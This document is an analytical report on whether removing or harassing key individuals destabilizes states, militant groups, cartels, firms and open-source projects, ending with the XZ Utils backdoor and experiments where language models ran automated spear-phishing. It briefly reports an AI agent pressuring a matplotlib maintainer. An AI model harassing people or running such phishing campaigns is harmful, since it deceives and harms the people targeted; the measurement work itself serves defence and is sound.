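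There is still no date for a presidential election. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reports that on October 29 Rodríguez promised a vote under a "renewed" electoral authority and presented herself as the guarantor of the transition, saying she knew how the state worked. Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) reports that she had ruled out holding the vote in the short term. She was still acting president on November 17. Mann's *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026) reports that she told The New Yorker she had never wanted to take part in elections, but answered "I don't know" when asked whether she would run.

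The Venezuelan state therefore kept working, and the same party kept the presidency. It is harder to say whether control changed. If Washington can now direct Venezuela's oil and foreign policy, an outside power has gained a large share of control without replacing the people in office. But Maduro's absence would probably not be the main reason for that control. The United States had shown that it could seize a president from his own capital, and it could offer sanctions relief. A hostile group that only drove a president from office would have neither advantage.

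### Iran after Khamenei

The attack on Iran removed many more people. On February 28, 2026, the first day of their war on Iran, the United States and Israel killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had held the post since 1989. The strikes also killed the defence minister, the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards, which protects the political system) and dozens of other senior officials. It is one of the clearest modern cases of a state losing many of its top leaders at once.

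Iran had a procedure for replacing the leader but no public heir. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the succession had been open since 2024, when the presumed successor, then president Ebrahim Raisi, died in a helicopter crash. Khamenei had privately picked three possible successors in case he did not survive the war, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Under Article 111 of the constitution, a council does the leader's job until a new one is chosen. The council, made up of President Masoud Pezeshkian, the chief justice and a senior cleric, Alireza Arafi, assembled the day after the killing, and Pezeshkian said on state television that it had "started its work", Dawn reported.

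The Assembly of Experts, an elected body of 88 clerics, chooses the permanent successor and, according to PBS, has to do so "as soon as possible". It chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba on March 8, eight days after the strike. The procedure produced a leader, though perhaps against the wishes of the elder Khamenei, who had reportedly opposed passing the position to his son.

The attackers seem to have targeted this procedure as well as the leader. *Striking the Top Without Invading* notes that strikes hit potential successors and targeted the Assembly of Experts with attacks on the city of Qom. President Donald Trump first said he had three good candidates to run Iran, then said that the strikes had "knocked out most of the candidates". The election still went ahead. Few institutions have as much redundancy in choosing a leader as the Assembly, which has 88 clerics. A winner needed 59 votes, so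 if that threshold is fixed, an attacker would have had to disable 30 of the clerics to make a choice impossible.

The killings continued after the succession. On March 17 Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. In August Mojtaba Khamenei gave that post to Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guards in the 1980s. Iran could still fight and bargain. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) reports that in late November Rezaei told CNN that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, including an end to its naval blockade of Iranian ports.

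### Who controls Iran now

The largest internal change has been the growth of the Guards' power, even though they lost their commander on the first day. Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime*, argued in March that this mattered more than the succession. In his view, the Guards were the one institution built to operate amid war, disruption and fear. He reported that US intelligence expected the regime to survive for the moment, weakened but more hardline. By the summer, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures, rather than one person, as leading the country's decisions.

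The new leader has added to the uncertainty by staying out of sight, so Iranians cannot easily tell how much he decides. The strike that killed his father also injured him, and he has not appeared in public, released an audio recording or made a broadcast since. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported in July that he had missed his father's main funeral ceremonies and had not sent even a written message.

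By early December, informed observers still disagreed about this. On December 5 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the Guards were "calling the shots" and suggested that they could remove Khamenei. *‘They are calling the shots’* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that Ratcliffe did not disclose the intelligence behind this view. Rezaei had recently put conservatives in charge of energy, food security and infrastructure, areas that the president's civilian government would normally run.

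Azizi, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, argues instead that Khamenei is consolidating power, and that hardliners close to him, such as Rezaei, are rising as a result. Stephen N R grants that the appointments could reflect such an effort, and adds that an influential society of seminary teachers had just recognized Khamenei as a marja, one of the highest ranks in Shiite Islam. New rulers often consolidate power in this way, but if control has moved from the clergy to the military, as Ratcliffe claims, that would count as destabilization. In either case, the regime has not collapsed, as Trump's talk of regime change had suggested it might.

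### What the war makes hard to separate

Iran is a demanding test of whether a state can survive losing leaders simultaneously, and it met the minimum requirement by naming a successor and continuing to govern. The case is much less useful for measuring how much damage the deaths did, because their effects are hard to separate from those of the rest of the war. Alrababah and Di Lonardo point to thousands of further strikes across the country, and the naval blockade has also damaged the economy.

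Some of these pressures could make decapitation look less harmful than it is. An external attack gives rival officials a reason to stay together and a pretext for repression. The Iranian regime also had recent experience of crises. It had survived Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 and suppressed mass protests in December and January. Alrababah and Di Lonardo note that its security forces stayed loyal throughout. A government that lost its leaders in peacetime, without that experience, might cope less well.

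It would be a mistake to attribute the present balance of power to the 40 deaths alone, because other effects of the war could make them seem more important than they were. Generals tend to gain influence in wartime whoever the ruler is, so the Guards might have expanded their role under Ali Khamenei too. His absent successor may be staying out of sight because of injuries and the fear of another strike, rather than because he lacks authority.

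Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's 2022 article covers autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years and left office between 1992 and 2019, by whatever route. A year later, the same regime was in power in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31% and a democracy had in 24%. The article names Khamenei's Iran among the countries where people were already wondering what would come next. On those figures, Iran would have been slightly more likely than not to have a different regime within a year of Khamenei leaving office.

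### Officials in constitutional systems

A president or prime minister usually has more power than anyone else in the state. If the death of a democratic leader has no detectable effect on growth or the form of government, driving out a deputy minister or a judge should rarely have one either. This is the strongest inference from the evidence on rulers, and it weakens the case for the more dramatic versions of the threat model.

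That inference is about the whole state, however, not the official's own institution. National growth figures would barely change if an election office missed its deadline or a court couldn't sit for a month. Junior specialists can also be harder to replace than presidents. Iran took eight days to replace its supreme leader, and a county might need longer to find a new election technician.

How much one person can decide alone matters more than their rank. Jones and Olken found the largest effects among autocrats who faced the fewest constraints, but some officials in democracies also have unconstrained authority over small areas. An agency head whose decisions nobody can review in time resembles an autocrat in this respect, while a central banker with one vote on a committee of nine cannot set policy alone.

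If a voting body such as a court is split five to four, replacing one judge in the majority can reverse its decisions for years, even though the court keeps operating normally. An attacker would need to drive out a particular judge and have some reason to expect a more favourable replacement, which depends on who makes the appointment.

Most harassment leaves its target in office, so in that respect it resembles a failed assassination more than a successful one. Failed attempts in autocracies had a modest effect, possibly because the surviving ruler cracked down. An institution under threat could similarly cause some of the damage itself, for instance by closing its hearings to the public or treating ordinary critics as suspects.

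## What happens to militant groups and cartels when leaders are removed

Governments have killed or captured the leaders of militant groups and cartels hundreds of times, so researchers have many more cases to study than they do for heads of state. The main statistical studies disagree about whether removing leaders works, even though losing one person should damage these organizations more than it would a ministry or a bank, because they have no constitution or court to settle who takes over.

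### Three studies of militant groups

Jordan (2009), in *When Heads Roll*, examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group's leader was removed. She checked whether the group survived for more than two years afterwards. Groups usually did, especially if they were old, large or religious. She concluded that losing a leader often prolonged the life of groups that would otherwise have dissolved.

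Three years later Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008. He measured how long each group lasted and counted it as ended once it had gone two years without a violent attack. Groups that had lost a leader to killing or capture were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that hadn't, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasts. If a group would normally have a 4% chance of ending in a given year, by Price's ratios losing a leader would raise that to between 14% and 24%, so the group would still probably survive the year.

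*Does Decapitation Work?*, by Johnston in the same issue, covers 118 attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders in a sample of 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Johnston compared the 46 attempts that succeeded with those that failed, as Jones and Olken had done for heads of state. A war was 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt than in the year of a failed one, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. Insurgents also carried out fewer attacks and fewer people died, though these effects became clear only after Johnston controlled for the region and the type of attempt.

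### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which outcome each study measures. In Price's data, only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader, about 30%, ended within two years. By Jordan's test, decapitation failed against the other 70%. Price thinks two years is too short and compares decapitation to chemotherapy, which can look harmful before it helps. That is a fair point for a government that can wait, but someone who wants to stop an election office from working in November gains little from an effect that may take ten years. Jordan's test is therefore more relevant to this threat model.

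Simple comparisons between groups that lost leaders and groups that didn't can also mislead, because the police have far more chances to remove a leader from a group that lasts 30 years than from one that lasts two. The groups that lost leaders therefore include many durable ones. By 2008, 71% of the groups that lost leaders had ended, compared with 58% of those that kept them, a much smaller gap than Price's ratios suggest. His model corrects for this problem by comparing groups of the same age and counting the effect of a loss only from the date it happened.

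The opposite bias arises if governments mostly catch the leaders of groups they are already defeating. To check for this, Price looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end eventually as other groups, which suggests that the loss itself matters. But his data included fewer than 20 such deaths, the result was only borderline significant, and none of these groups ended in the year of the death. Killing or capturing a leader made a group about seven times as likely to end in the same year. Some of that immediate effect probably came from the wider police or military campaign, which may catch many other members too. Groups also get some warning when a leader is ill, as regimes do.

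Johnston handles this bias better by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, though he doesn't eliminate it. He found that the two groups were similar in the countries' wealth, level of democracy and armed forces, and in the terrain and remoteness of the fighting, and differed noticeably only in population. However, none of these variables measures who was winning the war. Luck may decide whether a bomb kills its target, but about a third of the attempts took place in combat, where an army that is overrunning its enemy is more likely to reach the enemy's leader.

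One of the successes in Johnston's data shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a leader's death from other causes. The Angolan army killed Jonas Savimbi, who led the rebel movement UNITA, in February 2002, and the two sides signed a ceasefire six weeks later. Savimbi's death surely hastened the end of the war, but years of government offensives had already badly weakened UNITA.

Johnston also found that killing a leader raised the chance of government victory by about 37 percentage points, while capture had no clear effect. Capture removes a commander from daily operations almost as fully as death does, so the loss of the leader's skills can't easily explain the difference. Johnston suggests that a death damages morale more. Another explanation is that armies kill leaders most often when the government is already close to winning. Price, however, found no reliable difference between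 killing and capture.

Failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders seem to have had little effect. Johnston estimated that they changed a government's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. So the attempts did not measurably weaken insurgencies, or strengthen them by causing resentment.

### Age and religion

Price found that decapitation does most damage to young groups. In his model, the ratio by which it multiplies a group's risk of ending is

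ratio = e^(2.17 − 0.073 × age in years)

This gives about 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price thinks there may be no effect by then, presumably because the estimate is so uncertain. Jordan also found older groups more resilient.

Johnston's results, however, are weak evidence against an effect of age. In campaigns that had lasted up to ten years, governments won in about 30% of the years when they removed a leader and 2% of the years when they tried and failed. In longer campaigns, the figures were 45% and zero. The evidence is weak because the longer campaigns supplied only 27 observations, and the length of a campaign is not quite the same as the age of an organization.

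Jordan found religious groups especially resilient, while Price found them especially vulnerable. Price's counts suggest that both are partly right.

| Type of group | Ended by 2008, among groups that lost a leader | Ended by 2008, among groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 17 of 36 (47%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Nationalist | 23 of 36 (64%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |
| Left-wing | 49 of 55 (89%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
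| All, including right-wing | 93 of 131 (71%) | 44 of 76 (58%) |

Among groups that lost a leader, religious groups ended less often than nationalist or left-wing ones, which fits Jordan's account. But religious groups that lost a leader ended about twice as often as those that didn't, while nationalist groups ended at almost the same rate either way. Price writes that religious groups were almost five times as likely to end as nationalist ones after decapitation. The counts don't support that, and the figure makes more sense as a comparison of how much losing a leader raised each type of group's risk of ending. The table doesn't account for how long each group had existed, and the 24% is based on four groups.

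### Why some groups survive

In her 2019 book *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan argues that bureaucracy, popular support and ideology make groups resilient. In a bureaucratic group, deputies know their jobs and can continue the work using existing departments and rules. Popular support provides recruits, money and hiding places no matter who is in charge. Members who already share an ideology don't need a particular leader to sustain it. Old and large groups tend to survive partly because they are more likely to have built a bureaucracy.

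Price starts from the weaknesses of militant groups. He argues that they find succession hard because they are violent, clandestine and based on values.

Violence and secrecy make militant groups more dependent on their leaders. A militant leader has no legal authority, so he relies on charisma to persuade people to risk their lives, and his successor doesn't inherit it. Secret groups have reason to avoid written procedures, which would help the police, and a leader who fears a coup has good reason not to train a deputy. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared nobody to command in his absence. According to Johnston, his capture in 1992 crippled the group's bid for power.

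Members of a group based on values may follow a vision that the leader invented and that nobody else can explain as well. Price's examples include Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that lost more than 90% of its members during the 1990s, the decade when police arrested its leader. The arrest can't explain all of that decline, because the sect had just released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and police also arrested many other senior members.

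Jordan and Price largely agree about organization. Price thinks secrecy hurts a group mainly by preventing the bureaucracy that Jordan thinks protects it. They disagree about ideology, which Jordan thinks holds a group together without its leader and Price thinks makes the group depend on him. Which effect ideology has probably depends on where members got their beliefs. Kurdish nationalists were Kurdish before they joined a group, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's followers learned its doctrine from the leader whom police arrested.

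Neither theory has been tested very directly. Price found that a group's size made no difference, contrary to Jordan. He couldn't observe how bureaucratic the groups were, so he recorded whether each had one leader or several and called this a weak substitute.

### Cartels that survive and become more violent

Drug cartels are violent and clandestine too, but Price expects them to replace leaders easily because the profits attract candidates even when the job is very dangerous. He cites a leaked 2010 US Customs and Border Protection report that concluded that removing key cartel members had no effect on the drug trade.

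Removing cartel leaders can increase violence even if it leaves the drug trade unchanged. Calderón, Robles, Díaz-Cayeros and Magaloni (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, studied the campaign against cartel leaders that President Felipe Calderón began in 2006. They compared places where the authorities had captured or killed a cartel member with similar places where they hadn't. After a cartel lost a top leader, killings rose both among traffickers and in the general population. Losing a lieutenant increased violence only in places on trafficking routes. Most of the extra killing among traffickers came within six months, while the rise in other homicides lasted longer.

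Removing a cartel's leader can increase violence because rivals attack a cartel that looks weak and its own commanders fight over the succession. Local gunmen who no longer answer to a boss may also turn to kidnapping and extortion, which would explain why the danger to ordinary people lasts longer.

Johnston found less violence after insurgents lost their leaders, while Calderón and colleagues found more after cartels lost theirs. These results are compatible. Insurgents mostly fight a government, and their attacks fall if their organization weakens. Cartels fight each other over a market that remains when any one of them collapses, so weakening a cartel can lead to more fighting. A rise in violence after a removal therefore doesn't show that the cartel is as strong as before, since it may be breaking up.

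InSight Crime's *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (2026) traces the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) to the Milenio Cartel, which killings, arrests and internal splits had broken apart. Mexican forces arrested Milenio's leader in 2009 and killed a powerful ally of his in 2010. Removing leaders helped destroy Milenio, but the more dangerous CJNG took its place.

### The death of El Mencho

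CJNG could still act together immediately after losing its founder, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, on February 22, 2026. Mexican forces wounded him in a gunfight in Jalisco, and he died on the way to Mexico City. Within hours the cartel began what the Wilson Center's *The Killing of "El Mencho"* calls a coordinated nationwide offensive. The next day, ACLED's *Mexico* (2026) noted reports of violence, including roadblocks and arson, in at least 20 states. Miami New Times reported that at least 73 people died as a result of the operation.

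Many analysts expected violence to worsen after the death of CJNG's leader. Janes' *Death of CJNG leader very likely to exacerbate violence* (2026) predicted a long-term increase in several states, and RUSI's *The Limits of Decapitation* treated escalation as certain.

By October the outcome looked milder. Alcántara Contreras (2026), in *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de ‘El Mencho’?*, describes an assessment by the Overseas Security Advisory Council, a group of public and private specialists that the US State Department coordinates. The specialists found that CJNG had avoided a major internal fight, partly because its regional branches could keep working without orders from one leader. But they had seen no new large offensives or important territorial gains since February, which they took as a possible sign that government pressure was wearing the cartel down. Some violence continued,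 including drone attacks in the state of Michoacán.

It is less clear who controls the cartel. In July, the US National Counterterrorism Center identified Oseguera's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as the new leader (Castillo García, 2026, *'El 03' es el nuevo líder del 'CJNG'*). Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann (2026) were more doubtful in *US Names El Mencho's Successor*, noting that Valencia González had stayed almost entirely out of public view for nearly two decades. Mexico's security secretary, Omar García Harfuch, had said in June that the cartel was dividing into regional factions. He thought this hadn't caused a general rise in violence because the commanders held separate territories.

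Corona (2026), in *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*, reported that García Harfuch also described Oseguera as the cartel's direct link to Los Chapitos, a faction of the rival Sinaloa Cartel. A successor can't simply inherit a personal relationship like this, but Alcántara Contreras reports that CJNG allegedly kept supporting Los Chapitos in their war with another Sinaloa faction after Oseguera died.

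CJNG survived and kept its core function, but control may have passed from one man to several regional commanders. That could count as destabilization, although no outsider took over. The effect of its leader's death is hard to isolate because President Claudia Sheinbaum's government was also stepping up operations against other cartel leaders. Experts still disagree about the direction of change, and InSight Crime, in a profile updated in October, expects the cartel to continue expanding.

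### What carries over to lawful institutions

On both theories, losing a leader should disrupt a court, tax office or central bank much less than it would a militant group. The leader's authority belongs to the post rather than the person, and the institution can write down procedures and train deputies without helping an enemy or risking a coup. It can also advertise the job if no deputy is suitable.

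Some lawful organizations are more vulnerable to losing a leader. A new political party may depend on its founder's popularity, and the staff of a small charity or research group may have joined because of one person's vision. These organizations are young and based on values, with few written procedures, and Price and Jordan would expect succession to be hardest under those conditions. Being a founder may not be decisive in itself, though, because Price couldn't show that removing a founder did more damage than removing a later leader.

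Lawful institutions may be at a disadvantage in other ways. Their openness helps them recruit, but it also lets an attacker see who has just taken over. Valencia González could build power for years without the public noticing him, while a new election director's name may appear on the county website on the first day. People who replace a cartel boss or a militant commander have already accepted a violent life, but a lawyer considering a judgeship can often earn more elsewhere without receiving threats. A campaign of harassment could therefore delay replacement in a court more than a killing does in a cartel.

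These studies also measure outcomes that fit public institutions poorly. Price counts a militant group as dead when it has stopped attacking for two years. A court almost never ceases to exist, and it could lose half its capacity without any comparable event to record. An election office that fails for one day may have failed completely. The finding that most groups survive the removal of their leaders therefore gives only limited reassurance that an institution could meet a deadline after losing its own.

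Price suggests that a government could remove a militant leader without violence, by publicly shaming the leader or setting factions against each other. This is the closest that research on armed groups comes to studying the effect of discrediting a leader. In his data, a group was 5.8 times as likely to end in a year when it expelled its leader and 4.7 times as likely when the leader resigned, and he couldn't distinguish either effect from that of killing or capturing the leader. But a group often expels its leader because the group is already failing or divided, so these numbers probably overstate what a smear campaign could do to a healthy organization.

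Groups with allies were also up to 52% less likely to end than groups without them, which Price attributes to shared resources and information. Public institutions can often get similar help openly, for example when a neighbouring county lends staff to an election office or a court system assigns a judge from another district.

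## Sudden losses in firms, laboratories and software projects

A court or an election office has more in common with an ordinary company than with a cartel. Companies and laboratories also lose people suddenly to accidents and illness, which are usually unrelated to how well the organization was doing. Economists have used these losses as natural experiments, often with thousands of cases, so their estimates are more precise than those for rulers or militant leaders.

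### Chief executives in hospital

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, linked Danish records of who runs each company to records of how long each resident spends in hospital, covering 12,753 firms between 1996 and 2012. They compared a firm's results in years when its chief executive was in hospital with its results under the same person in other years. This separates the effect of an absence from differences in ability between chief executives.

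A ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability (profit as a share of assets) by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. The absence from work was probably much longer than ten days. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed an average of 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay.

Output probably fell by much less than 5.8%, because profit is what remains after costs. If a firm sells goods worth 100 million kroner and spends 90 million, its profit is 10 million. With costs unchanged, a 0.58% fall in sales would reduce that profit by 5.8%.

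The stress of running a failing business might put a chief executive in hospital, which would make the absence look more harmful than it was. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore looked only at conditions that medical research doesn't link to stress, and the effect remained. The heads of thriving firms might also hurry back to work, so the researchers replaced the length of each stay with a prediction based on how long Danes with the same condition usually spend in hospital. The effect remained in that test too.

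*Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), an earlier version of the study with 8,798 firms, found that the damage was smaller a year after the stay and undetectable after two years. Stays of less than five days had no detectable effect.

The loss depended on rank and was about half as large when another senior manager went into hospital. The loss was also large in family firms and firms without a board, where few other people can make important decisions.

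Another early draft by the same economists, also called *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), found that firms did worse after the death of their chief executive or a member of the chief executive's family, but not after the death of a board member. The family deaths are the closest match to harassment in any of these studies, because the executive keeps the job but is distracted or distressed. They also give some support to the idea that an attacker could damage an institution through a leader's relatives. However, most harassment is less severe than losing a child or a spouse, and the firms' performance declined but did not collapse.

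### Workers in small firms

Institutions depend on many people who are not their leaders. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied about 34,000 worker deaths in German firms with 3 to 30 full-time staff. They excluded workers who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, so the firms had little warning of the deaths studied. They matched each firm with one of the same size and similar pay that had a surviving worker of the same age, sex and education as the one who died.

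On the first July 1 after a death, about six months later on average, firms were 0.34 workers short. The death had reduced their workforce by 0.87 workers rather than one, because some of the people who died would have left anyway. Firms had therefore closed about 60% of the gap. A year later they were 0.12 workers short, and after that the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

Replacing people was expensive, though. Surviving colleagues' pay rose by about 0.6% in the first year, and they became slightly more likely to stay. A firm that could easily have hired an equally good outsider would have had no reason to pay its existing staff more. Jäger and colleagues used a wage model to estimate that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary, while employers in surveys usually put the cost at about a month's pay. The low estimate allows for the possibility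 that colleagues earned more partly because they worked longer hours.

By contrast, when managers or highly skilled specialists died, colleagues in other occupations tended to earn less afterwards, perhaps because their work had depended on the person who died. These estimates are imprecise, but they fit the Danish finding that some absences make everyone else less productive.

The German results may make small organizations look more robust than they are. Jäger and colleagues had no suitable data on revenue or productivity, so they could see that a firm had filled the post but not whether the replacement did the job as well as their predecessor. They also studied only firms that stayed in business throughout the period, so a bakery that closed after its only baker died would not appear in the data. The data also exclude government offices.

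### Scientists and inventors

Among researchers, the loss falls mainly on close colleagues and lasts much longer. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 leading academics who died suddenly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. According to MIT News, projects already under way were unaffected and the decline appeared only several years later. This timing means the main problem was probably the loss of a source of ideas rather than having to find a new co-author.

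Inventors suffer a similar loss when a collaborator dies. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used US tax and patent records to follow people whose co-inventor had died early. Their 2015 draft counted 4,714 such deaths. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by later citations, was 15% lower. The effect came from close-knit teams, whose members had become more valuable to each other through years of working together, experience that a new colleague with the same skills would lack at first. Disruption at the employer didn't explain most of the loss.

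The wider field can do well even when the star's collaborators don't. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They used software that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked, and compared those fields with similar ones whose stars had lived.

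After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so their decline reduced the field's output by roughly 2%. Within five years, growth in other people's work had fully offset that loss.

Most of the new work came from outsiders to the field rather than the star's established rivals, and it was especially likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. But fewer outsiders entered where the star's collaborators could control funding or publication.

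These counts exclude the star's own papers, which are the most direct loss. A field also has no deadline. Five years may be a short time in biology, but it would be far too long for a team that has to deliver a vaccine by next winter.

### How large the losses are

These effects range from a loss of a few per cent of output, to a lasting loss for close colleagues, to the failure of the organization.

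| Loss | Average effect | How long it lasted | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive in hospital for ten days | Profitability down 5.8% | Smaller after one year, undetectable after two | A few per cent of output, probably less |
| Death of a worker in a small firm | 0.34 fewer staff at first | About two years | Probably a few per cent of output |
| Death of a star scientist | Collaborators' quality-adjusted output down 5–8% | No recovery observed | Lasting loss to close colleagues |
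| Death of an inventor | Co-inventors' citation-weighted patents down 15% | At least eight years | Lasting loss to close colleagues |

These losses did not typically destroy the organization, but averages can hide rare failures. Bennedsen and colleagues found that financial distress became more likely after a chief executive was hospitalized, and the German study could not have detected closures. Failure is easier to find among software projects, many of which depend on one unpaid person.

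### The truck factor

Companies rely heavily on open-source software, which is code that anyone may use and change. Its developers measure a project's dependence on individuals with the "truck factor", the smallest number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated each project's truck factor from records of who wrote and changed each file. They took it to be the size of the smallest group of developers who were the main authors of at least half the files. A project with 100 files has a truck factor of 1 if one person is the main author of 60 of them, and at least 2 if nobody is the main author of more than 30.

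In a sample of 1,932 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, 57% had a truck factor of 1 and 25% had a truck factor of 2. All the main developers had left at some point in 315 projects, or 16%. Of these projects, 41% survived by attracting at least one new main developer, and 64% of the survivors did so within a year. About one project in ten in the sample therefore lost all its main developers without finding a replacement.

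The figures are much worse for less popular software. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 36,464 projects, including many small ones. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those had attracted a new main developer. In 96% of the recoveries, a single person was responsible for the rescue, so most of the rescued projects were probably still fragile.

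Popularity probably explains much of the gap between 16% and 90%, but the definitions differ too. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if the project received a contribution from someone else at least a year later. A project that stopped when its only developer quit would not have counted as a loss, so their survival rate of 41% is probably too high. But some developers who seemed to have left were only taking a long break. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35 to 55% chance of returning.

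The findings on project age also conflict. Surviving projects were younger than the others in Avelino's data but older in Nourry's, so age is not a reliable predictor of whether a project will recover.

Losing every main developer is also less serious for a program than losing every judge would be for a court, because the existing code still works. Even the projects that Avelino and colleagues classed as not surviving typically received 126 further changes from minor contributors. The danger is that a serious flaw will appear when nobody knows the code well enough to fix it.

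Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 people who had taken over abandoned projects. About half did so because they used the software themselves. Their most common difficulty was lack of time, followed by lack of access to the main copy of the code, sometimes because the owner had disappeared without giving anyone else permission to change it. A successor may therefore have the skill and motivation to maintain a project but lack the authority to change its code. Some respondents thought their project had never been at risk because a company was paying for it.

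### How a stranger gained control of XZ Utils

XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools used in many Linux systems, depended on a volunteer named Lasse Collin. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) describes him as "the lone unpaid engineer in charge". In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful improvements.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists seven messages that people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens sent to the project's mailing list between April and June 2022, most of which were complaints about slow progress or calls for a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy, then wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested that Collin hand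 over part of the work. On June 29, Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code without asking, and in March 2023 they published their first official release. In February 2024 they added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Five weeks later, on March 29, the developer Andres Freund warned the public that he had found it. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two popular Linux systems, and Debian had just removed it.

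The complaints were probably part of the attack. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online. The effect of the pressure is harder to judge. Collin had already written on May 19 that Jia Tan might get a bigger role, when the list had seen only one complaint from Kumar and a question from Ens. Jia Tan had also done real work for the project and, as The Intercept (2024) reported, built trust among its developers. The pressure may have hastened a decision Collin was already considering, but it would have achieved little without a helpful candidate available.

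This was destabilization by the definition used here, because an attacker gained partial control of the project. The attacker did so without removing or discrediting Collin, whose approval made Jia Tan look legitimate. Collin could also take back control of the project's website once the attack became public.

The case also shows a risk in the usual advice to recruit a second maintainer. The earlier calculation of redundancy assumed that every backup was honest, but here the backup was the attacker. Rescues of abandoned projects also often begin with an unknown volunteer offering to help. Newcomers contributed to 48% of the recoveries that Avelino and colleagues studied, so a project that refused all strangers would lose one of its main ways of surviving.

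Nothing in this campaign required AI. The seven short emails took almost no effort to write, and an AI agent can now pressure a maintainer by itself, as one did when it attacked matplotlib's Scott Shambaugh. Most of the effort went into more than two years of competent programming under a false name.

### When one person matters most

The people who were hardest to lose had knowledge that nobody else shared. A sole maintainer knew the code, and an inventor had years of experience with the same partner. Written instructions can pass on some of the maintainer's knowledge, but probably much less of the inventor's.

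They also tended to have no deputy who could act in their place. That would explain why a chief executive's illness did so much damage in firms without a board, and why some programmers who took over abandoned projects struggled to get access to the main copy of the code. A deputy needs permission to act as well as the ability to do the work, and an institution can grant that permission in advance.

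Finally, abandoned software projects often had no paid job to offer a successor and had to wait for a volunteer. German firms filled most of the gap within months because they could advertise a salary. Collin had no employer who could hire help when he fell behind, so he had good reason to accept it from a stranger.

A public office can normally offer a salary, so its staff should be easier to replace than volunteer maintainers. However, the German firms didn't have to fill posts whose previous holders had left because of threats.

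## Tests of how far AI lowers the cost of targeting one person

Whoever attacked XZ Utils spent more than two years winning one maintainer's trust. Few attackers would put that much work into a single target, but AI might do much of it for them. The best measurements of how much it helps come from experiments on phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link or reveal a password. In spear phishing, which is tailored to the recipient, the attacker has to learn about a person and write something they will believe. This is also much of the work in impersonation and personalized harassment.

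### Personalized phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people in and around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. One group received an ordinary phishing email, the second an email written by human experts, the third an email that AI had researched and written alone, and the fourth an AI email that a person could correct before it was sent. The AI's unaided emails did as well as the experts', and human correction raised their click rate only from 54% to 56%.

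The AI found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and profiled the wrong person 4% of the time. Its work cost about four cents per email. The researchers did the same job by hand for four people and spent an average of 34 minutes on each.

The tie with the experts is weak evidence, though. Each group had only about 25 people, so either click rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The experts also sent one message to their whole group, so the experiment didn't compare AI with a person who had researched each target.

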